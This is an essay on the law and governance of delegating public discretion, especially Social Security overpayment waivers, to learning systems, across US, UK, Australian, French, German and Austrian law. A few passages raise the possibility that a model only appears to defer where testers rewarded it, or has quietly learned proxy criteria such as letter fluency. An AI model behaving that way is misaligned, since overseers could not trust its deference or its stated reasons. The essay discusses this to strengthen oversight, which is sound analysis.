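# Delegating Public Discretion to Learning Systems Whose Goals Are Uncertain

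## What is delegated, to whom, and why a learning system differs

Legislatures give public officials powers that take judgement to use, such as the power to forgive a debt to the state or to open an investigation. Officials have always handed part of this work to subordinates, and some now hand part of it to learning systems, which are software whose behaviour comes from training on data or feedback, not from rules that its makers wrote out. Delegating to such a system raises the question, which old legal doctrines address, of when the holder of a power may let somebody else use it. More recently, researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, have also worried that nobody can yet fully verify what a trained system pursues.

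Delegation happens whenever another person, body or system makes a choice that in practice decides how an official uses a power, even if the power was never formally transferred. If an official signs every recommendation a clerk puts on the desk, the clerk is exercising the official's power.

### Discretion and why statutes grant it

Discretion is lawful freedom to choose between outcomes where the rules do not settle the answer. In "The Model of Rules" (1967), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguishes three senses of the word. In one weak sense, an official has discretion when applying a standard takes judgement. A sergeant ordered to take his five most experienced men on patrol, for example, must work out who they are. In a second weak sense, an official has discretion when nobody higher up may reverse the decision. In the strong sense, an official has discretion when the authority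 above has set no standard for the choice, as when the sergeant may take any five men he likes. People can still criticise him for choosing stupidly, but not for disobeying orders.

When a delegate exercises judgement under a standard, a supervisor can at least in principle check the answer against that standard. When a delegate has strong discretion, there is no standard to check the answer against, and the supervisor has handed over the choice itself.

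Legislators leave such gaps partly because they cannot foresee the cases and partly because they lack the expertise. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, traces the American pattern to 1887, when Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission because judges and legislators could not handle railroad rates with the speed and sophistication required. The political scientist Michael Lipsky described discretion among frontline workers in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). Teachers, police officers and welfare workers have more cases than they have time for, and their rules are vague or conflicting, so they rely on routines and shortcuts. Lipsky argued that these routines in effect become the policy that the public experiences. If he is right, writing more rules does not eliminate discretion, because frontline workers still choose which claims to investigate and whom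 to believe.

### The power to waive an overpayment

The US Social Security Administration, which pays federal pensions and disability benefits, sometimes pays people too much. Under the U.S. Code's *Overpayments and underpayments* section, 42 U.S.C. 404, it must get the money back by cutting later payments, demanding repayment or taking the person's tax refund. But under subsection (b), there "shall be no" recovery from a person who is without fault if recovery would defeat the purpose of the benefits or would be "against equity and good conscience". When the agency judges fault, Congress requires it to consider any physical, mental, educational or linguistic limitation the person has.

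Lawyers call this a power to waive recovery, but the wording is mandatory, so an official who finds the conditions met cannot collect anyway. The U.S. Supreme Court stressed the text's "imperative voice" in *Califano v. Yamasaki* (1979). The official exercises discretion earlier, when judging under a standard whether this person was at fault and whether collecting from her would be inequitable. The official's decision is not final, since a claimant who loses can go on to a hearing, then to the agency's Appeals Council and then to a federal court.

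In the same case, the Court distinguished two kinds of decisions made by the same office. Whether the agency overpaid someone, and by how much, is mostly computation, and a review of the papers will usually catch mistakes. Waiver depends instead on judgments about fault and equity, and the Court held that a person who requests it must be offered an oral hearing before recovery starts. Under the Social Security Administration's *When waiver may be applied and how to process the request*, a request also pauses recovery until officials have made their first decision on it.

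How much judgement the phrase leaves open depends on later interpretations. *Against equity and good conscience; defined*, a 1988 Social Security Administration regulation, confines it to a few situations. Either the person relied on the payment, or on a notice of it, and so gave up a valuable right or changed position for the worse, or the person lived in a separate household from the one overpaid and never received the money. The person's finances are "not material". In one example, a widow relies on her benefits to put her daughter in private school, then learns after almost a year that they were never due. In another, a man resigns from his job when his pension arrives, learns three years later that the award was a mistake, and is by then too old to get the job back.

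The federal appeals court for the western states thought this too narrow. *Quinlivan v. Sullivan* (1990) concerned a prisoner who went on receiving disability benefits for two years after Congress had barred them for certain felons. He did not know that the law had changed, and he wrote to the agency himself after it sent him a booklet. By the time he was out of prison and the dispute reached the court he had spent the money, and he had no income and a psychological impairment. The judges held that Congress had intended "a broad concept of fairness". The agency gave way for that region only: in the Social Security Administration's *Acquiescence Ruling 92-5(9)* (1992), it told officials to weigh all the facts, including income and assets, for claimants living in nine western states and some Pacific territories. So an official deciding an Oregon case must look at the claimant's poverty under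 the very phrase that makes poverty immaterial in Ohio. (The claimant in Ohio can still plead poverty under the other exception, for recovery that would defeat the purpose of the benefits.)

The Social Security Administration also gives its staff instructions for applying the regulation. Under *Against Equity and Good Conscience* (2024), signing a lease on a more expensive home in the expectation of benefits can count as a change for the worse, but a pay-as-you-go gym membership or the deposit on an expensive vacation does not. These examples are not exhaustive, and an official still has to decide whether a particular claimant signed the lease because of the benefits or would have moved anyway.

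### The chain of principals, and the developer outside it

An official who decides a waiver acts for someone else, whom economists and lawyers call the principal, and that principal has a principal too. The public elects Congress, Congress gave the waiver power to the head of the agency, the agency wrote the regulation and the instructions, and an official applies them to the widow's letter.

At every step in the chain of delegation, those given power may not use it as intended. Cuéllar and Huq (2022) point out in *Artificially Intelligent Regulation* that regulators may have different preferences from legislators, be too close to the industry they regulate, or slack off. Expert work is harder to control because overseers cannot follow it. Caputo recalls that Justice John Paul Stevens admitted, during deliberations over a technical dispute about air pollution, that when he got "so confused"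 he would "go with the agency". Still, there are remedies. Voters can remove legislators, legislators can cut budgets, courts can quash decisions and agencies can discipline staff.

Nobody elected the developer of a learning system and no statute gave it public power, yet it chooses the training data, the feedback and which requests the model will refuse. Cuéllar and Huq saw this difficulty with simpler tools. Legislators who try to bind regulators by writing an algorithm into law must rely on technologists to build it, and the technologists may not follow the legislators' intentions faithfully either.

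Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that contractors were involved in 72% of the fully deployed federal uses for which agencies had described the development. According to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026), 102 federal uses ran on versions of Microsoft's Copilot and 25 on Anthropic's Claude. A developer can set limits that officials have no legal authority to lift. After Anthropic refused to let its AI be used for surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Trump administration ordered agencies to drop the company's software. A contract can help, for instance by requiring notice of changes, but a developer cannot promise what it does not know about its own model.

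### A junior official, a program and a learning system

Suppose, hypothetically, that a senior official with a backlog of waiver requests wants to delegate some of them.

A junior official would read the widow's letter much as the senior one does. She knows without being told that a school place is harder to give up than a gym membership, and if she is unsure, she can ask. She may be lazy or prejudiced, but supervisors have long experience with these faults in people and can look for the signs.

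A program of written rules is the opposite kind of delegate. It can calculate the overpayment and check whether the request arrived within thirty days, and it does both the same way in every office. When it produces a strange result, administrators can trace the logic line by line, as Brookings notes of traditional database queries. But it cannot weigh anything that its programmers did not reduce to a rule beforehand. Someone could program "equity and good conscience" as a set of thresholds, but the program would then apply them without anyone considering the widow's circumstances.

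A learning system has some of the junior's range and some of the program's uniformity. A language model can take in a rambling letter and produce a reasoned recommendation, at any hour and for every office at once. But the official can't supervise it by reading its written rules, as with the program, or by relying on a shared human background to guess how it will treat an odd case, as with the junior.

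Nobody can see inside a junior official's head either, and a model is easier to examine in one respect, because a tester can run the same case a thousand times with one fact changed, which an employee would not tolerate. But supervisors can draw on a lifetime among people when they guess how an official thinks, and they have no comparable basis for guesses about a model. A peculiarity in a model also affects every file that the agency gives it, whereas a junior official's peculiar idea of fairness affects only one caseload.

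### How training shapes behaviour

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token, meaning a word or a piece of one.

1. They start with random parameters and an enormous body of text. The model gets a passage up to some point and assigns probabilities to what comes next. Software then computes a penalty, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually followed. A *p* of 0.5 costs about 0.7, and a *p* of 0.01 costs about 4.6.
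2. Calculus gives the direction in which to nudge each parameter so that the penalty shrinks a little. The software makes the nudge, moves to more text, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The result continues text fluently, though it will continue a rant as readily as it answers a question.
3. Developers train it further on examples of good answers, which people have written or selected.
4. Then comes feedback. People, or other models standing in for them, compare pairs of answers. A common method is to train a second model to predict their preferences and to adjust the first so that its answers score higher. Where a task has a checkable result, such as code that must pass a test, the check can supply the score.
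5. An agency usually receives the model in finished form. Its staff write instructions in ordinary language, attach the file and read what comes out.

Cuéllar and Huq see a democratic benefit in training. Developers of a predictive tool define a "cost function", a penalty for the gap between its predictions and the true outcomes, and to write one they must state precisely what goal the tool serves. The public could then inspect the goal and the trade-offs. This argument is good for a tool that an agency builds for a single job, but much weaker for a general-purpose language model, whose training penalties concerned text prediction and raters' approval and did not include one for treating a widow inequitably.

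No one places a goal inside the model and confirms that it is there. Training scores outputs, and any internal arrangement that gives the right outputs on the training cases earns the same score. A system trained on ten thousand past waiver decisions might agree with officials on 95% of files it has not seen. It may have learned to look for reliance and loss, or for fluent, orderly letters, if people with strong claims tended to send those. The two criteria would give almost the same results on the old files. They would give different results when someone with a good claim writes in broken English, a difficulty that Congress specifically told the agency to consider.

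A system "pursues" an outcome, in the sense used here, if its choices tend towards that outcome across cases, including new ones, whether or not it has wishes or consciousness. An official cannot determine what a system pursues by inspecting its parameters, which are billions of unlabelled numbers. Interpretability research, which tries to work out what those numbers compute, has so far given only partial answers. Asking the model does not settle the question either, because training also shapes the account it gives of its own reasons. Caputo hopes that progress in alignment and interpretability may eventually let overseers verify the substance of official decisions, but treats this as more speculative than the article's other proposals.

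### Two meanings of "uncertain goals"

An official faces goal uncertainty when they cannot know what a system will pursue in cases unlike those it was tested on. Some alignment researchers use similar words for a property they would like to build into machines. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell argued for machines that treat their principal's preferences as unknown and keep looking for evidence about them. The off-switch game, a small mathematical model, shows when such a machine would let a person turn it off.

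The waiver power shows how a system's uncertainty about its principal's aims differs from officials' uncertainty about the system's goals. A system designed to treat its principal's aims as uncertain might send a file back with a question about whether the claimant's poverty should count, while a system with settled leanings that nobody has discovered would just decide. Officials would like to resolve their own uncertainty, but they might well want to preserve the system's. Designing a system to be uncertain doesn't tell officials what its goals are, because they still have to find out whether it really defers when it is uncertain or has only learned to refer cases in the situations where testers rewarded that.

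### How much governments use these systems

The fullest public count of government AI use in the United States is the inventory that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, compiles from agencies' reports. The 2025 edition, updated in April 2026, lists 3,611 uses, 445 of them "high-impact". Government Executive puts the growth since 2024 at 105%, from 1,757 uses, while Brookings puts it at 69%, which implies about 2,140 uses in 2024. Some of the rise reflects better reporting. NASA's count went from 18 to 425, which its spokeswoman attributed to fuller disclosure, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

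Most of these uses do not delegate discretion. Agencies commonly listed summarising text, finding patterns in data, predictive modelling and chatbots, and many entries are for back-office work. Many are not in operation. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) puts the number deployed or piloted at 1,818, about half.

The number of AI uses labelled high-impact is a closer measure of delegated discretion, but it is still not a count of it. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* told agencies to apply minimum risk practices to AI that could have significant effects, and the label applies when the AI's output is "the principal basis" for a decision or action. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported 215 of the 445 uses with this label, including a tool that summarises clinical data and a voice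 bot for its call centre. Errors in either could hurt a patient, even though using them need not involve delegating a legal choice.

The high-impact label probably misses some real delegations too. Agencies presumed a further 110 uses to be high-impact and then decided that they were not, often because the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that this "can be really hard to tell" when a system informs a person who then decides. If an official relies on an AI summary without checking the material behind it, the summary may determine the outcome but still count as assistance. Outsiders can do little to check, because more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about risk measures, according to Brookings.

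Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning*, are more alarmed by the same inventory and see in it many plans to hand sensitive functions to AI, though most entries could still be mundane. At the Administration for Children and Families, two tools pick out job descriptions and grants that conflict with the president's orders against diversity programmes, and choosing which grants to question is already a use of official judgement. The State Department was more cautious about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps. In FedScoop's *State Department eyes agentic AI for taking on ‘high-volume workflows’* (2026), its acting chief data and AI officer said that the department was still exploring them, that employees would be responsible for the outcomes, and that people would still make foreign policy decisions.

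The Social Security Administration reported 17 uses that support service delivery and benefits processing, about half of its total. Readers cannot tell from that number alone whether any of them involves a judgement like waiver. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not appear in the inventory.

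## Checking that the law permits the delegation

Before a senior official hands waiver requests to a learning system, she has to find out whether the law allows it. A court can set a decision aside because the wrong person made it, without considering whether the result was fair. Five questions mostly settle whether the delegation is lawful. They are best taken in order, because an unfavorable answer to an early one often makes the later ones pointless.

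1. Who holds the power?
2. May that person pass it on?
3. Does the statute allow a machine to decide?
4. Does the power include discretion?
5. Can the system change its own rules?

### Who holds the power?

A statute normally gives a power to a named office or body, such as a minister, a commissioner or a board. Political announcements can obscure who holds the power. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, a virtual assistant from the state's online services portal, as his minister for public procurement. Under Albania's constitution only a person who could sit in parliament can become a minister, so software cannot hold the office. The president's decree on the new government made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. The power to award a contract stays with the people and public bodies that Albanian law names, and a company that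 loses a tender must bring any complaint against one of them.

French judges reach a similar result through what *The Contentious Issues of Governance by Algorithms* (Guglielmi, 2023) calls a legal fiction. They treat the competent authority as the author of any act based on an algorithm, although the authority has usually bought the software from a company that may keep the rights to it. Guglielmi asks whether such a decision comes from its supposed author's will. Technical staff turn legal language into ordinary language and then into code, settling small points that the law left open, which he calls "microstandards". With this fiction, a claimant knows whom to sue, but it doesn't show that the authority decided anything.

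### May that person pass it on?

Common-law courts presume that someone to whom a legislature has delegated a power may not delegate it again, a principle lawyers often cite in Latin as *delegatus non potest delegare*. A legislature that picks a particular holder for a power probably had a reason for the choice. The Canadian scholar John Willis argued in 1943 that the presumption is about what the legislature meant, and that the wording or purpose of a statute can displace it.

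The presumption against delegation is strong for powers to punish or judge. In *Barnard v National Dock Labour Board* (1953), a local board had left the suspension of dock workers to its port manager. The English Court of Appeal held that the board had no power to delegate a disciplinary function, so the suspensions had no legal effect.

If courts applied the presumption strictly to ministers, government could not function, because no minister can read every file. In Britain, the *Carltona* principle, from a 1943 case, solves this problem. During the war an official in the Ministry of Works requisitioned a food factory, and its owners complained that the commissioners who formally held the power had never considered the matter. Lord Greene answered that an official's decision is, constitutionally, the minister's own. On this view nothing has been delegated. The minister answers to Parliament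 for the decision and for leaving it to someone unsuitable. The principle has limits. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court quashed Gerry Adams's convictions for trying to escape from internment in the 1970s, because a junior minister had made the detention order and the legislation required the Secretary of State to consider it personally.

A learning system is hard to count as one of the minister's officials, because Lord Greene's reasoning relied on a department of people who owe duties to the minister, understand what she wants and face discipline if they ignore it. A model owes no duties, and a company outside the department shaped its behaviour. The best argument for counting it as an official is that the minister can answer to Parliament for choosing a bad system just as she can for choosing a bad clerk, but she cannot judge a system's suitability in the way she judges an official's if nobody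 can tell what it will pursue in unfamiliar cases.

The other route is to call the system a tool, so that the official who uses it still makes the decision. That is easy to accept for a calculator, but harder when the system has weighed whether a widow relied on her benefits and the official has only pressed a button. English local councils can't use *Carltona* in any case. The Local Government Act 1972 lets them delegate functions to committees, officers and other councils, and that list does not include software.

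American federal courts treat delegation within an agency differently from delegation to outsiders. In *U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), the federal appeals court in Washington presumed that an agency may delegate decisions to its own subordinates, but not to outsiders unless Congress has authorised it. The court struck down the Federal Communications Commission's (FCC) delegation of certain decisions about telephone competition to state regulators, partly because such arrangements blur who is accountable. An agency may still take advice from outsiders if it makes the final decision itself. It is unclear whether a vendor's model counts as a subordinate or an outsider, since the agency runs it but did not make it.

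#### The constitutional argument in the United States

Congress's original grant of power to the agency must also satisfy the nondelegation doctrine, a constitutional rule that requires Congress to give the recipient an "intelligible principle" to follow. The test is lenient. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court applied it and upheld, by six votes to three, a scheme in which the FCC raises money from telephone companies to subsidise service for poor and rural customers. A private non-profit company helps to run the scheme and projects how much money it needs. The challengers argued that the FCC had handed its power to that company, but the majority found that the FCC made the decisions with the company's advice.

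Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Assessing Automated Administration*, conclude that American administrative law contains no intrinsic barrier to government AI, even where it replaces human judgement. They observe that the Supreme Court has long accepted goals as vague as "public interest, convenience, and necessity". They also argue that automation could make government more accountable, because machine-learning algorithms work only if somebody states their goals "clearly and with mathematical precision". On the use of private developers, Coglianese and Lai think that courts object to private delegation mainly because a private body may serve its own interests, whereas an algorithm optimises whatever objective its operators define. They therefore see no risk of corruption from the algorithm itself, as long as its operators act responsibly and government actively oversees them.

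They are probably right that the nondelegation doctrine won't stop an agency from using AI. If Congress has given the agency an adequate principle, that principle still applies when the agency buys software. But their argument from precision, like Cuéllar and Huq's about cost functions, is weak for language models, whose training objectives don't mention equity. Even an agency that trains its own system on past decisions has specified a penalty for disagreeing with those decisions, not the principle in the statute.

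The reply about corruption also depends on the operator defining the model's objective. But the developer of a rented model has already settled much of its behaviour, with its own customers and costs in mind. *Consumers' Research* helps the agency only to the extent that the model advises and someone in the agency decides.

Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron make a broader objection in "The Automated Administrative State" (2021). Courts and legislators tolerate broad delegation to agencies largely because agencies have expertise and can respond flexibly to cases. An agency that hands its judgement to software it doesn't understand weakens the justification for giving it that power. This is an argument about legitimacy, and a court might accept it and still find no doctrine under which to strike a system down. Coglianese and Lai would answer that software should be compared with actual officials,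 who are often tired, biased and inconsistent. They cite large differences between officials' decisions on Social Security disability benefits. That is a good reason for Congress to authorise automation, but it doesn't show that Congress has done so.

### Does the statute allow a machine to decide?

Some legislatures have expressly allowed computers to make official decisions. Under section 6A of Australia's Social Security (Administration) Act 1999, the head of the department may arrange for computer programs under his or her control to make decisions. The law then treats each decision as the department head's own, through what lawyers call a deeming clause. Britain has had a related provision since the Social Security Act 1998, which allows a computer to make the Secretary of State's benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation.

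Deeming clauses settle who made the decision, but Australian and British legislators wrote these two for programs that follow written rules. An officer can be "responsible" in a fairly full sense for a program that adds up contributions. It's less clear what responsibility or control requires when the program is a language model that a vendor may update next month. A court might read the clauses to cover any computer program, but it might also hold that a system nobody in the department can predict isn't under the department head's control.

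*Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) shows what can happen without such a clause. Mr Pintarich owed the Australian tax office a large sum, including interest that the Commissioner had the power to waive. An official entered details into a computer system that generated a letter, and did not check the letter before it went out. Mr Pintarich read it as an offer to accept about A$839,000 in full settlement, interest included, and paid. The tax office later demanded the interest.

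Two of the three judges in the Federal Court held that the tax office had not made a decision to remit the interest. They reasoned that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it, and the official had never concluded that the interest should be remitted. Justice Kerr dissented. He thought that the legal meaning of "decision" had to change as agencies automated their work, and that it was unfair for the tax office to deny that its letter was a decision when any reader would take it for one.

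Under the majority's rule, if a learning system produces an output and no person reaches a conclusion, the citizen may have nothing to rely on when the output is favourable, and perhaps no "decision" to challenge when it isn't. Justice Kerr's view protects the citizen better, but it makes it easier for an agency to start using a machine to make decisions without asking the legislature. A deeming clause avoids the problem if it covers the power in question.

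The Australian government's Robodebt scheme used automated income averaging to raise unlawful debts against benefit claimants. In 2023 a Royal Commission into the scheme recommended a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions, and the Attorney-General's Department began consulting on one in late 2024. A narrower change takes effect on 10 December 2026, when agencies and companies covered by the Privacy Act must disclose in their privacy policies certain uses of computer programs in significant decisions. This duty does not give agencies any new power to automate decisions. The Law Commission, which recommends reforms to the law of England and Wales, included automated decisions by public bodies in the programme of work it published in 2025.

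Austria went further in September 2026. Its procedure law required a human being to approve an authority's decisions, so full automation needed new legislation, according to the official notes published by Parlament Österreich. *Österreich erlaubt Bescheide ohne Menschen* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 23 September the lower house passed a new section 18a, which would let authorities issue written decisions entirely automatically, through written rules or AI. The upper house still had to agree, which Cornelißen described as a formality.

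The safeguards are unusually concrete. According to APA-OTS's *KI in der Verwaltung* (2026), a parliamentary press release, the government must first specify by regulation which subject areas are suitable. The responsible state secretary, Alexander Pröll, said that only high-volume work such as similar grant applications would qualify. Authorities must be able to intervene at any time, run test phases and keep checking that the decisions are lawful. Each automatic decision must carry a label. If the recipient objects, the decision lapses and the authority must decide again. Heute's *KI statt Beamte* reports that recipients have two weeks to object and need not give reasons.

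This objection is an easy remedy for someone who notices a mistake. It is less helpful to a person who can't understand the letter, and it doesn't address mistakes in the recipient's favour, since nobody has a reason to object to them. Süleyman Zorba, a Green member of parliament, complained that responsibility for errors remained unclear and that the right to object was the only protection.

### When does assistance become a decision?

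European data protection law limits how far an official can avoid the need for authorisation by having a person sign each file. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by an EU or national law that includes suitable safeguards.

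In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on it. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the bank decided. Accepting that argument would have left a gap in the person's legal protection, because the bank could not explain the score, and SCHUFA, which could, would not have made a decision.

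The same reasoning applies to a public authority that buys a fraud score or an eligibility ranking and nearly always follows it. However, Article 22 restricts how an authority may use powers it has under other law and does not itself grant any.

Britain has since loosened the restriction. Since February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has generally allowed organisations to make significant decisions automatically if they tell the people affected, let them make representations and contest the outcome, and provide human intervention on request. A stricter rule remains for decisions that use sensitive data such as health information. A decision counts as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved, and the government can further define meaningful involvement by regulation. The Act makes data protection less of an obstacle, but a British official still needs authority to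 delegate, either from a statute or from a principle like *Carltona*.

Under OMB's memo M-25-21, US federal agencies use a "principal basis" test to determine which systems are high-impact. Before using a high-impact system, an agency must test it and assess its impact, including its expected benefits and its effects on the people concerned. The agency must then monitor the system, train its operators, provide human oversight and a way to stop it, seek feedback from users and the public, and offer affected people a route to human review or appeal where appropriate. An agency that can't meet these requirements must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. The memo is an instruction about managing risk, so it can't authorise an agency to delegate a power that Congress told a person to exercise.

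Much therefore depends on what counts as a principal basis. M-25-21 presumes that AI used in federal employment decisions is high-impact. However, FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel agency, advised that some hiring tools generally are not. These include tools for writing job announcements, evaluating applicants, checking files before an offer and analysing hiring figures. OPM reasoned that an official who independently reviews the data, evaluates the logic and then adopts the AI's work has supplied the justification for the decision, so the AI's work is not its principal basis.

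Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology welcomed the clearer guidance but worried about applicant evaluation. He said an AI summary or recommendation can strongly influence who gets a job, and agencies could use it without the minimum safeguards. OPM's test is sensible when an official really does the work again, but agencies classify a tool before they know how officials will behave with it. Under *SCHUFA*, a court would look at how heavily the official actually relied on the score. That is a better question, but it is hard to answer in advance.

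### Does the power include discretion?

Under the rule against fettering, officials may adopt a policy for using their discretion, but they may not apply it so rigidly that they stop considering individual cases. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1971), a ministry refused a company an investment grant for gas cylinders on which it had spent more than £4 million, because each cylinder cost about £20 and the ministry's policy excluded items under £25. The House of Lords allowed the policy because the ministry had been willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

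A program of written rules almost inevitably breaks this requirement if it makes the final decision on a discretionary power. A learning system may do better because it can take account of facts that nobody foresaw. But it may also have learned to ignore some kind of fact, in which case it fetters the discretion in every office that uses it, even though nobody adopted a policy. Officials could disclose and defend a written £25 threshold, but they may not know that a system has learned one.

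German law has a general rule against fully automating discretionary decisions. Section 35a of the federal administrative procedure act, as reproduced in Lexmea's *VwVfG Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, allows an authority to issue a decision fully automatically only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither *Ermessen* nor *Beurteilungsspielraum*. *Ermessen* is a choice between legal consequences, such as whether to revoke a licence once the grounds exist. *Beurteilungsspielraum* is latitude in judging whether a condition applies, as when examiners grade a candidate, and courts review such judgments only in part. Most vague words in a statute do not create this latitude, because German courts decide for themselves what they mean.

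Both requirements must be met. For example, the law on public broadcasting fees permits fully automated notices in *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* and repeats that discretionary decisions are excluded. *Algorithmenbasierte Verwaltungsentscheidungen* (Guckelberger, 2024) reports that most German states have copied the federal rule. Tax and social law instead allow an authority to fully automate a decision if there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case.

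Some lawyers think the general exclusion goes too far. A legal study published by Duncker & Humblot argues that an authority may in principle automate decisions even where it has latitude, and that automation becomes unlawful only where the special circumstances of a case may need consideration. This is plausible for the many discretionary powers that officials already exercise by formula. But it is hard to know beforehand which files contain special circumstances, especially if the same system sorts them.

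Bavaria no longer follows the common German position. The Bayerische Staatsregierung's *Fünftes Modernisierungsgesetz Bayern* (2026), a bill to reduce bureaucracy, allows authorities to use AI and fully automatic procedures "subject to other provisions", and to issue decisions entirely by automatic means. It does not exclude discretionary decisions. The state parliament has since passed the bill, and Antenne Bayern's *Was darf KI?* reports that AI may in future make discretionary decisions, which until then always needed an official. Bayerische Staatszeitung lists grants, public procurement, admission to markets and simple building permits among the first intended uses.

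Opposition members objected that the law contained neither limits nor transparency, and the Green politician Johannes Becher called it a blank cheque. Florian Herrmann, the head of the state chancellery, replied that people also make decisions that fail in court, and that the law only makes delegation possible. But because it does so for nearly every power, the authorities themselves must decide which cases are suitable. They must also satisfy the GDPR. The two new provisions set out no safeguards, so an authority would have to find them elsewhere in Bavarian or federal law.

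Baden-Württemberg kept the exclusion of discretion in its September 2025 draft. The Bundesregierung (2026) plans to bring a bill amending the procedure act to the cabinet in the last quarter of 2026, so the federal rule could also come up for discussion.

Austria's position is less clear than Pröll's examples suggest. Heute, citing the technology news site heise, reports that the new law also covers cases with discretion or latitude, while a ministry representative assured parliament that AI would never weigh evidence. The regulations that select the subject areas will matter more than either statement.

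### Can the system change its own rules?

A legislature may permit automation because it knows what rules the machine will apply. If the machine can revise those rules, the permission covers less than it seems to. France's constitutional court addressed this point in *Décision n° 2018-765 DC* (2018), after about sixty senators challenged a law that widened the use of algorithms as the sole basis for individual administrative decisions. The senators argued that officials would give up their duty to assess individual situations. They thought self-learning algorithms made this worse, because the administration could not know which rules had produced a decision, and nobody could publish the rules before the algorithm formed them.

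The court upheld the law, but only on a fairly narrow reading of it. The administration may assess someone's situation by algorithm alone according to rules and criteria that the controller (the body responsible for the data processing) has defined in advance. The algorithm may not apply any rules other than existing law. Three conditions follow:

- The decision must state that it rests on an algorithm, and the person can ask for the algorithm's main characteristics. If secrecy prevents the administration from disclosing how it works, it can't be the sole basis.
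- The person must be able to appeal within the administration, which may not then rely exclusively on the algorithm, and afterwards to a judge.
- The algorithm may not process sensitive data, including data about health, ethnic origin or political opinions.

The court added that the controller must master the algorithm and its changes well enough to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how it was applied to her. Algorithms that can revise their own rules "without the control and validation" of the controller therefore can't be the sole basis of an individual decision. This restriction applies only when that control and validation are missing, though people often repeat it as a ban on machine learning. An authority that trains a model, tests it, freezes it and approves each new version can reasonably argue that the model doesn't revise its own rules.

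Freezing a language model's parameters still leaves a problem under the earlier part of the decision, because the controller never defined in advance the criteria that training produced. A court might accept the authority's instructions to the model as the rules. But if the model also gives weight to spelling or politeness, it is applying a criterion that no one defined. Freezing the model does not reveal such criteria, so the authority may be unable to give the detailed explanation that the court requires.

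### The waiver power under American and German law

In the United States, the waiver power belongs to the Commissioner of Social Security. 42 U.S.C. 902 allows the Commissioner to delegate decisions to "officers and employees" of the agency. A learning system is neither, and the waiver section contains no deeming clause like Australia's. An agency lawyer could argue that the Commissioner decides through the system as a tool, but that argument is weakest where the system itself judges fault and equity.

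American law has no general rule like Germany's against automating discretionary decisions, so the judgement that "equity and good conscience" requires doesn't by itself rule out delegation. The oral hearing that *Califano v. Yamasaki* requires before recovery comes closer to ruling it out, because a system that reads files can't replace an official who meets the widow and judges whether to believe her. A waiver can be granted on the papers without that hearing, so automated grants are easier to defend than automated refusals, though the Commissioner would still have to find legal authority for them.

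US federal law has no general rule like the French one on self-revising algorithms. The agency must still follow its own regulations, and courts expect it to explain a change of policy, which would be difficult if the change came from a vendor's update. If the system's output were a principal basis for the decision, the agency would also have to meet the minimum practices in M-25-21. The safest lawful arrangement is for the system to organise the file or recommend an outcome, and for an employee with delegated authority to decide on the evidence.

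Suppose instead that the German pension insurance fund had overpaid the widow. German law would consider her reliance early, when the fund decides whether to take back the award. Under section 45 of the tenth book of the Social Code, her trust in the award usually deserves protection if she has spent the money or made arrangements that she can't reasonably undo, unless she was at fault in specified ways. If the fund still has a claim against her, section 76 of the fourth book lets it waive that claim if collecting it would be inequitable "in the circumstances of the individual case". The fund exercises this power through its staff.

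Full automation of this waiver is governed by section 31a of the Social Code's tenth book, the separate test for social law that Guckelberger describes. That section does not mention discretion. Section 35a would rule out full automation if it applied, because the fund has discretion. In 1971 a joint panel of Germany's highest federal courts treated a similarly worded power to waive taxes as discretionary as a whole, including the judgement of what is inequitable. Bavaria's new law doesn't apply either, since the Social Code has its own procedure.

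So the fund must ask whether there is any reason for an official to handle the individual case. There nearly always is when the waiver is on grounds of equity, because the statute requires the fund to consider individual circumstances. Section 31a also requires an authority that automates decisions to consider relevant facts the person provides that the automatic process would miss, and the widow's letter about her daughter's school contains many. If her file contains health data, the GDPR adds a stricter condition for any solely automated decision. Having an official sign whatever the system recommends would not avoid these problems, given *SCHUFA*.

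The fund has more freedom to delegate a related power. Section 76 also lets it write off a claim when collecting the money would cost too much in proportion to the debt. A program can compare the two amounts, and often nothing in the debtor's letter could change the result.

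## Deciding which judgements should stay with people

An official who has found a lawful way to use a learning system still has to decide how much to use it. It helps to first separate the kinds of judgement the power involves. Deciding a waiver request takes several, and the reasons for keeping a person involved are much stronger for some than for others.

### Five kinds of judgement in the waiver power

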